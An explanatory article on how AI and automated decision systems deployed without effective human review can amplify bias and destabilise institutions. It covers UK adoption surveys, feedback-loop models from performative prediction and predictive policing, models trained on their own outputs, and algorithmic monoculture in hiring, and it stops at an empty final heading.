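# Bias and instability from AI deployed at scale without supervision

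## What unsupervised deployment at scale means

Institutions have long let software make decisions about people and money. Banks score loan applicants, employers filter job applications, welfare agencies select claims to investigate, and trading firms buy and sell by program. More recently, many have added language models, which read and write text, and AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions such as sending messages or changing records. Deployment of any of these systems is unsupervised when its outputs take effect without a person effectively checking each one. The worry is that unsupervised deployment enlarges existing bias against some groups and makes institutions less stable, because many decisions can go wrong together before anyone notices.

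A deployment is unsupervised when nobody checks the system's decisions, however the system was trained. Unsupervised learning is a separate idea, a training method in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. A fraud detector trained that way is still supervised in deployment if an analyst reads every alert. A credit model trained on carefully labelled past loans, on the other hand, may refuse applicants overnight without anyone reviewing the refusals. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly by itself, and the software doesn't have to use machine learning. Several of the best-documented failures came from fairly simple rules, including welfare scandals in which governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

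### Where the person stands

Suppose a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 7% chance of defaulting. The estimate leads to a recommendation to refuse the loan, a person or a program refuses it, and a letter goes out. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate these steps into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The separation is useful because the same model can be used in very different arrangements, and it matters to the applicant whether a person reviews the file before the letter goes out.

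People who design such systems usually classify them by the human's position relative to "the loop". With a human in the loop, a loan officer approves each decision. With a human on the loop, the model decides by itself while the officer watches and steps in on exceptions, such as files the software marks as unusual. With a human over the loop, managers set the goals (an acceptable default rate, say) and review monthly totals, and they may never open a file. *The Mills Review*, an independent review of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a finer scale. As FindKnowDo's *FCA Review Charts AI's Reshaping of UK Retail Financial Services* summarises it, the human goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who monitors while the AI acts within set limits.

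An output is unsupervised if no person examines it before it takes effect. This includes most outputs of systems with a human on or over the loop. Calling an output unsupervised is not in itself a criticism, since few people would want a human to approve every decision a spam filter makes.

The harder case is a system whose human reviewer is there in name only, which leaves it in effect unsupervised even if it is documented as supervised. A reviewer who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to read it. Even with more time, reviewers will mostly agree with the model if overruling it requires a written justification and agreeing doesn't, or if they see a score without the facts behind it. Errors can also be hard to spot from the output alone. IFoA's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report from the UK actuaries' professional body, warns that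 AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time", and cautions against reading too much into the phrase "human in the loop". In experiments, even reviewers with time and authority often fail to catch biased advice.

### Bias, amplification and instability

Bias here means a systematic difference in outcomes or errors between groups that the purpose of the decision does not justify. The purpose of lending can justify refusing more people with heavy debts, but not using a model that wrongly predicts default more often for one ethnic group than for another. Reasonable people disagree about many cases between these two, so a measured gap between groups is a reason to look for bias but does not by itself prove it.

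Bias amplification means that a system's bias is larger than the bias of whatever it is compared with, so the claim that "AI amplifies bias" can be tested only against a stated comparison. Suppose a model approves 61% of one group and 59% of another, and nothing in the purpose of the decision justifies the difference. If the officers it replaced had a gap of 1 point, the model doubled the bias, but if they had a gap of 4 points, it halved it. If the past decisions in its training data also had a gap of 2 points, the model reproduced that bias without amplifying it, even if it doubled the bias of the officers.

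Institutional instability means that an institution's decisions swing, fail together or have to be reversed in bulk, so that it cannot do its work reliably. Examples include a benefits agency that has to reopen several years of decisions and a market in which buyers disappear within minutes. Instability and bias can occur separately. A model that treats every group alike may still bring down a payments system, and a biased lending rule can operate for decades without disruption.

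### Three senses of scale

"At scale" can mean that one institution makes a very large number of decisions, that many institutions use the same model, or that decisions come faster than people can follow. The three often occur together, but they cause different kinds of harm.

Volume is the simplest. With the same 2-point gap and half the applicants in the disadvantaged group, an officer who handles 1,000 cases refuses 10 people (2% of 500) who would have been approved at the other group's rate. A model with the same gap that handles a million cases produces 10,000 such refusals. In general, the number of extra refusals is N × s × g, where N is the number of cases, s is the disadvantaged group's share of them and g is the gap.

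A thousand officers who each had a 2-point gap would also produce 10,000 extra refusals between them, so the model is not a thousand times as biased as one officer. The difference is in how the refusals are distributed. Real officers vary. Some would have a wider gap, some none, and a few might have a gap in the other direction, so an applicant refused by a harsh officer can hope for better luck at another branch. When a single model makes every decision, applicants who resemble the people it misjudges will be misjudged in the same way each time they apply.

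Volume also makes bias easier to detect. With approval rates around 60%, chance alone typically moves the difference between two groups of 500 by about 3 points, so this officer's 2-point gap can't be distinguished from luck. With two groups of 500,000, chance typically moves it by only about 0.1 points, and a 2-point gap is unmistakable. This is a real argument for models over officers if the institution records who belongs to which group and checks for gaps, because it can then find the problem and correct it in one place.

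Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many institutions rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Small institutions can form one too. If ten small employers buy the same screening tool, an applicant whom the tool misjudges may lose all ten jobs, and a fault in the tool affects all ten employers at once. Many financial firms share AI suppliers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and financial authorities across 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, so many evidently used more than one supplier. Firms that share a supplier may still make decisions with different models. For example, a bank may summarise documents with an OpenAI model and score loans with its own statistical model.

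When AI makes trades in a fraction of a second, people have no chance to intervene and can only audit the trades afterwards. Slower work can also become too much for people to check. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that AI now writes so much code for financial firms, so quickly, that traditional manual review is becoming less effective. Speed is most dangerous when many systems use the same models or information. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it warned that they could amplify price swings and pressures on liquidity, the ability to find cash or a buyer at short notice.

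### How common it is

The available surveys measure unsupervised deployment only indirectly. The broadest official figures come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), for which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. About 16% used AI. Of these, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of what the AI produced, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none.

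A year later, interviewers put similar questions to 3,503 businesses for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026) reports that use of AI had doubled to 32%, while the share of users who checked outputs had slipped to 81%, and 8% of medium-sized firms reported no checking. The fall from 84% could be sampling error, but the doubling is too large for that and matters more. Firms that used AI and did not report checking it rose from about 2.6% of all businesses in 2025 (16% of the 16% using AI) to about 6% in 2026 (19% of the 32% using AI). Some of these firms may not have known whether outputs were checked.

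These numbers probably overstate how closely firms supervise their AI. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know what staff do with chatbots on their own, and "some checking" could mean a glance at one output in fifty. But most of this use has little to do with decisions about people. In 2025, 85% of the businesses with AI used it to process or generate text, and marketing and administration were the most common areas of use or planned use.

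Finance has the most detailed figures. The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about agents for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 firms answered the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with limited real-time human involvement. At most 9% were using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

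Unsupervised use can extend beyond the 2%. In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and an agent can follow its rules without anyone checking what it does. Oversight after the fact also looks patchy. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. For systems bought from outside, 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances and 24% claimed a thorough understanding of the product, according to 凤凰网. These figures are self-reported by a fairly small group of regulated firms answering their regulators.

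Besides agents, banks use other kinds of model to assess credit and stop suspicious payments. The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered AI in general. Tech Monitor reports that 55% of the uses in that survey involved some automated decision-making. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* puts the fully autonomous share at 2% of uses. The 2% figure from 2026 is a share of firms, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that autonomy stayed level.

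A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, fairly close to the 46% whose agents act within rules. Much of the disagreement with the regulators may come from different definitions of autonomy. Figures from vendors call for more caution. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) carries a tag for Dataiku, which sells AI software, and its headline figure probably comes from that company.

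There is less evidence on public administration, which the British business surveys leave out. The UK government keeps a public register of the algorithmic tools its departments use. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models* (2026), a technology company's own count, found 161 records in the register in December 2026. Of the 38 added that year, 22 involved large language models, compared with 29 of 100 in 2025. The count shows what kind of tool departments are adopting, but not whether an official reads the output. Among the 130 central banks and other financial authorities in the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 48% were still exploring AI or not using it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were extending its use.

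Hiring is the worst measured of the three fields. There is almost no official data on how many applicants are rejected without a person reviewing the decision. One indirect indicator is from the 2024 survey of UK finance, in which 65% of AI uses in human resources came from outside suppliers, the highest share of any business function, according to Tech Monitor. Employers who buy their tools may well be buying the same ones.

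### What different kinds of evidence can show

Adoption figures show exposure to AI systems, but other evidence is needed to show harm. Researchers can use mathematical models to prove that a harm follows from stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold at an actual bank. Such models are the natural way to study feedback loops, in which an AI model's decisions shape the data that it or its successor learns from. Tests of language models, such as those using pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, measure bias precisely but under artificial conditions. Experiments with human reviewers can isolate how a biased suggestion affects a person's judgment, although volunteers have less at stake than caseworkers and usually less experience.

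Measurements of systems in use give the most direct evidence, but they are rare, mostly because outsiders need the institution's data to make them. The fullest accounts of failure come from inquiries and courts, because these can compel documents and testimony. However, they examine cases that had already gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often failures occur, and cases caused by a fixed rule offer only indirect lessons about machine learning. Market simulations let researchers run the same crash many times, though with traders much simpler than real ones. Institutions' own records, such as monthly counts of submissions or complaints, can show strain as it happens, but they seldom show how much of it AI caused.

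## Mathematical models of decisions that become training data

A lender that expects many defaults charges high interest, and high interest pushes some borrowers into default. When the lender retrains its model on those loans, the defaults its own rates caused look like evidence that the borrowers were risky all along. A one-line mathematical model of this feedback loop shows how such loops can amplify bias and make an institution's decisions unstable.

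### A one-line model

Let θ be the default rate that the lender's model predicts for a group of borrowers, and let a be the rate at which they would default if the lender treated them as no risk at all. Suppose that each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε points of actual defaults, through higher interest. The lender then observes a default rate of a + εθ, and retraining makes that the next prediction:

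θ(next) = a + εθ

If a = 4%, ε = 0.5 and the first prediction is 4%, the lender observes default rates of 6%, then 7%, then 7.5%, and the predictions settle at 8%. In general they settle at θ = a/(1 − ε), where the predicted and actual default rates are equal. An ε of 0.5 therefore doubles a, and an ε of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In this example, the model ends up predicting 8% and 8% of borrowers default, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

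Suppose two groups have the same a, but the lender's records wrongly add 1 point to one group's default rate in every round. Feedback amplifies this bias from the original 1-point recording error to a gap of 2 points when ε is 0.5 and 10 points when ε is 0.9. An error only in the first model would fade, because each retraining multiplies what is left of it by ε.

At ε = 1 the prediction rises by a in every round, and above 1 each rise is larger than the last. No possible default rate is an equilibrium, so the rise ends only when the lender stops lending or nearly everyone defaults. Amplification and instability therefore come from the same process at different values of ε, and a loop that multiplies bias by ten is already close to instability. Predictions can also reduce what they predict, as when inspections deter fraud. In that case ε is negative, and the predictions swing above and below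 the equilibrium. The swings die out if ε is above −1 and grow if it is below −1.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this result. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. In their framework θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data that the previous model brought about. Whether this settles depends on three quantities:

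- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if probability were soil.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. When the parameters or the data change, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times as much.
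- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. The loss curves upward by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance. In the one-line model with squared error, γ equals β, so the condition becomes ε < 1. A shallow bowl (a small γ) is dangerous because a slight shift in the data can move the lowest point a long way, producing a very different model that shifts the data again.

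Retraining can still converge when this condition, which guarantees convergence, is not met. Perdomo and colleagues show only that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes this as a loss of guarantees. The theorem does not cover current systems that use neural networks, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

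One of their examples shows that retraining can fail even without large numbers. Suppose an agency inspects a sector whenever its model puts the risk of fraud at one half or more. Inspection stops all fraud, and without inspection fraud is certain. When the model predicts fraud, inspectors come and find none. The retrained model then predicts no fraud, so the inspectors leave and fraud returns. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 and 0, and it never settles.

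Keeping old data can reduce such swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the one-line model with ε = −1.5, retraining on the latest round produces ever larger swings, while averaging the latest two rounds makes the swings die out. Averaging can't stop the steady growth that occurs when ε is above 1.

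A stable model may still be unfair, and optimising for accuracy can make it more so. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, an outcome would occur for 60% of one group and 40% of another if predictions had no effect. With a feedback strength of 0.25, retraining settles at about 63% and 37%. The model with the lowest error after deployment predicts 70% and 30%, and produces actual rates of 65% and 35%. It is overconfident, but its error is lower because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who optimised for accuracy in deployment would widen the gap between the groups' actual rates from 20 points to 30.

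### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol, and officers record crimes mainly where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded because no officer is there to see them.

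Even if both areas have the same crime rate, patrols generally don't end up evenly divided, as they should. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Suppose the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, only because police used to patrol A more. A's long-run share then averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. More data doesn't remove the old bias, though on average the bias doesn't grow. This is the one-line model with a = 0 and ε = 1, in which any starting value stays the same.

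With unequal rates it does grow. Let x be A's share of patrols, and let λA and λB be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each area. A's share of new records is then

xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB)

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, an even split of patrols gives A 47.6% of new records, which is its true share of crime. But patrols follow the records, so A's share of patrols drops below half, and its share of new records then drops below 47.6%. A's share of new records is always slightly smaller than its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, although B has only a tenth more crime.

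This long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. By the same equations, B's record must grow about 2,000-fold to go from equal to A's to twice as large, which would take longer than any police force would exist. The shift is faster if old records drop out of the urn at random, in which case the ratio of A's record to B's halves about every seven average record lifetimes. Larger differences between areas also speed it up. In a simulation that Ensign and colleagues based on drug crime in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. The true rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of two areas, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn was sending practically all of them there.

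Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer is. Let w be the weight on residents' reports and 1 − w the weight on police discoveries, and assume that both follow the true crime rates. The long-run share of patrols in A is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ is A's true share of crime and κ = w(λA + λB) / [(1 − w)(λB − λA)]. For rates of 10% and 11% this gives:

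| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. With half the weight on reports, the error is barely 1 percentage point, but it grows when the areas differ more. At rates of 10% and 20%, for example, A gets 27% of patrols instead of 33%.

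According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%. The extreme version of the urn model therefore fits drug possession, which has no victim to call the police, much better than burglary.

Reports have their own bias. Residents who regard the police as legitimate are more willing to report crimes, as *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research, and some studies find less willingness in poor neighbourhoods. Outside data of this kind stops the runaway process, but the process then settles at the wrong value. In the one-line model, such data lowers ε but leaves an error in a.

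As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often police visit the area. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. A's chance of gaining a record is then 0.9 × λA × 0.1, and B's is 0.1 × λB × 0.9. The patrol shares cancel out, leaving the ratio of the true rates, λA to λB. Reports from residents don't need this filter. In simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true rates. Applying the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, made its predictions fluctuate around the right values, whereas without the filter they varied widely from run to run.

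The correction discards most of what officers find in the area they visit most. It also assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop and search more people per patrol in A, they will find more crime per patrol there, and the filter will preserve that bias.

### Simulations with city data

Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The researchers recorded which parts of the city the algorithm would have flagged on each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents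 at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

In that result, the algorithm reproduced a bias in its data without any feedback. To test feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

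The Markup (2021), an investigative news outlet, pointed out that the study used no predictions from a deployed system. PredPol also did not sell predictions of drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on police records. They also argued that the feedback result would hold even if their estimates of drug use were wrong. They are right about the feedback result, since that run depends only on the police records and the extra 20%, but the claim that the targeting was unfair does depend on the estimates.

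Amplification also depends on what police would do without the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under PredPol and under hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods showed feedback. In five of the eight combinations of crime type, officer numbers and reporting, PredPol had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods, and in seven it detected the most crime. But its bias grew faster, so a longer run might have reversed the ranking. In some settings patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so a loop can amplify a pattern in its records regardless of which group the pattern harms.

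PredPol's founders ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the software chose the locations and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against a large immediate effect relative to human analysts. The trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use, as Semsar and colleagues note, so the feedback question remains open.

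### Five routes back into the data

The lender's interest rate changes whether borrowers repay, while the patrol changes only which crimes enter the record. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five types of feedback loop by what the decision changes. They simulated each type on an imaginary video platform with 1,000 users in two groups, and retrained the recommendation model after every round.

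| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Speakers with an accent give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | The groups' interests moved to opposite extremes |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against one group disappeared |
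| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only how the people it hired perform | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate causes a default | Predictions settled too high for one group and too low for the other |

Each result depends heavily on its assumptions. The sampling loop was so destructive partly because every user who left made room for a new one, who was more likely to come from the group that was already larger. The feature loop helped because each recommendation produced accurate new information about the user, which gradually replaced the biased measurement. Credit scores are corrected less reliably, because only applicants who get a loan can show, by repaying it, that their score was too low.

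The loops can occur together. A lender's refusals may discourage a group from applying (sampling), keep its members' scores low (feature) and leave the lender without data on how they would have repaid (model). Correcting the training data would address only the last effect. People may also respond strategically, for example by opening extra credit lines to raise a score without becoming more able to repay.

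### Models trained on their own outputs

People publish the output of language models and image taggers online, and developers later collect it as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this amplifies bias. If two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart, a model that always gives the most likely label calls every woman a nurse. Adding its labels to the next dataset raises the proportion of women labeled as nurses. A model that samples its labels, calling a random two thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors, mislabels more photographs but leaves the proportion in the data unchanged.

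Suppose that each round adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. Let δ be the most by which training adds to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total amplification never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m

This bound is the resting point of the one-line model, with a = δ and ε = k/(m + k), the share of new data labeled by models. A 1-point bias from training can grow to at most 5 points if models label 80% of new examples, and to at most 2 points if they label half. With no new human labels, ε is 1 and the formula gives no upper limit.

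In the experiments, the size of δ mattered most. On a set of images in which half showed dogs, the model's share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, with models labelling 80% of the new data. On photographs of activities that skew female, 70% of the human labels were female. The first model labelled 90% as female, and after 16 rounds the share was 97% when models labelled 80% of new images and 95% when they labelled half. Most of this amplification, 20 points, came in the first round of training, before any feedback, and the loop added another 5 to 7. For activities that skew male, the share of male labels also rose.

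In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model complete the biographies from their opening words, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested how well it recognised the professions of men and women from real biographies, and their index of the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Meanwhile, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

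Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before ordinary quality measures show a problem. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved. Later rounds are weaker evidence. The MMLU score fell from 42 to 32 over the five rounds, which a developer would notice, and the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. When they restarted each round from the earlier model trained on human text, the gap rose less, to 17.9. When the model wrote new biographies from three examples instead of completing old ones, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. The model had half a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and the researchers added no new human-written biographies during the loop.

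### What outside data, exploration and correction change

Exploration means sometimes acting against the model's advice to learn what happens. In the model loop of Pagan and colleagues, this happened by accident when random noise pushed a few members of the neglected group above the cut-off, and the data from them slowly corrected the model. Deliberate exploration, such as admitting a random sample of applicants the model would refuse, is faster, but the institution has to analyse the results properly. Suppose the officer in the urn model picks an area at random on one day in ten and adds any crimes found there to the common record. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, area A then gets about 32% of patrols in the long run, which is better than none but well short of 47.6%. Counting only the crimes from the random days would give the right answer, but collecting enough of them would take far longer.

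The same holds for the lender. If ε is 0.9 and the lender ignores the prediction for a random tenth of borrowers, retraining on everyone lowers the effective ε to 0.81, and predictions settle at about five times a instead of ten. Retraining only on that random tenth recovers a. But exploration does little for a sampling loop, because the random sample can't include people who no longer apply.

Human correction works best when models label data, because a person can look at the photograph and change the label. If models supply 80% of new labels and people replace half of those with independent judgments, ε falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the largest possible amplification falls from 5δ to about 1.7δ. If people approve whatever the model suggests, neither number changes, and if they absorb its bias, even the labels they write unaided are no longer independent. When a loan is refused or a street isn't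 patrolled, a reviewer has no outcome to correct. The reviewer can create the missing data by overruling a refusal, which is a form of exploration.

Few studies have tested bias corrections over many rounds of retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that did, 22 of them about recommender systems. Only about a quarter of the 24 measured both fairness and performance. The review also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first but later failed to contain the bias. A single fairness test before launch is therefore weak evidence about a system that will retrain on its own decisions.

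Outside data helps whenever the model's decisions did not shape it. Fresh human text can help a language model in this way, and other banks' repayment records can help a lender, because some of the applicants it refused will have borrowed elsewhere. If the other banks use the same model, they will have refused those applicants too, and their records will also lack repayment data on them.

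## Mathematical models of many institutions using one model

Sharing a model changes outcomes from the first round of decisions, whereas a feedback loop takes time to build up. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the employers decide independently, all three reject the same person 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. If they use the same model with the same cut-off, this rises to 40%, because they all reject the same people. No employer has become stricter or less accurate, and the average applicant still passes 1.8 of the three screenings, but the share of applicants who pass all three rises from 21.6% to 60%.

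Most real cases probably lie in between. If the employers follow a shared model for a random half of the applicants and judge the others separately, 23.2% of all applicants are rejected by all three.

### How many independent judges there are

Ten employers who make similar mistakes know less between them than ten who make unrelated ones. Let each employer's score be the applicant's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent errors would give σ²/n, so the effective number of independent judges is

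n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten employers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred employers would give 1.98, and no number of them could give more than 1/ρ = 2. The formula also makes the group look slightly better than it is, because averaging can't remove an error that every employer makes in the same direction, such as marking down one ethnic group.

The correlation that matters is between employers' errors, since two accurate employers will give similar scores simply because both are right. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that human recruiters also make correlated errors. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. Replacing human recruiters with one model therefore loses less diversity than it would if their errors were fully independent.

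### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing a model can make the employers themselves worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but hidden from them. Each firm chooses between a private ranking by its own recruiter and a ranking by a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives the same list to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

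Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely (the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings). The best candidate is then ranked first 57% of the time. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, the firm that hires first gets a candidate worth 143 on average, whether it uses the algorithm or a recruiter. The firm that hires second averages 105 with its own ranking, but only 100 with the ranking the first firm used.

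The difference comes from cases in which two separate rankings would disagree about the top candidate. In those cases, a second firm with its own ranking gets its first choice, while a second firm using the shared list always gets the list's second choice. A separate ranking gives the second firm another chance to notice someone the first ranking placed too low. If the shared list puts the best candidate last, both firms miss them. In this example, both firms miss the best candidate 14.3% of the time with a shared list and 11.6% of the time with separate rankings.

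Now let the algorithm improve a little, so that each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 2.2 times less likely and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

| This firm's ranking | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Shared | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms choose it, each gets 123.9, less than the 124.1 it would get if both relied on their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

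They prove that such a case exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate on either list must be worth more on average than that list's runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm's hire is worth the same with either ranking. By the second condition, its hire would be worth more if the rival went back to a recruiter, so both firms would gain if they both returned to their recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, adopting it is each firm's best choice, but both firms end up worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

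### When sharing does little harm

In the three-candidate example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The firms wouldn't both adopt a less accurate algorithm, and both would gain from sharing a more accurate one.

The first condition can also fail. In the Plackett–Luce model, the top candidate is drawn at random, with better candidates more likely to be drawn, and the draw is then repeated among those who remain. The second place on a shared list is therefore already a fresh draw, so the second firm gains nothing from an independent ranking of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better with the shared list than with an equally accurate ranking of its own. They proved that their conditions hold for the Mallows model with any number of candidates.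 For two common kinds of random error in the scores, Gaussian and Laplacian, they proved this only for three candidates.

The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates and Gaussian errors, the value of the firms' hires falls by about 4%, and in one with three firms, it falls by about 0.2%. They can also construct cases in which the total value is negative, because a bad hire may cost a firm more than the hire produces.

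The damage is limited if no hire has negative value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the original model, which Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, to any number of firms and rankings. It proves that firms choosing rankings in their own interest always get at least half the total value they would get from the best possible choice of rankings. This is because each person a firm would hire under the best choice has either already been hired by another firm, so their value isn't lost, or could have been hired by that firm if it had switched rankings.

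The guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everyone else. A model that is biased against a group can violate this condition. The guarantee weakens as the violation grows and disappears in the extreme. The guarantee also assumes that firms have a choice, but a small employer may not have one if its recruitment software has a built-in scoring model.

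### Picking on the same person

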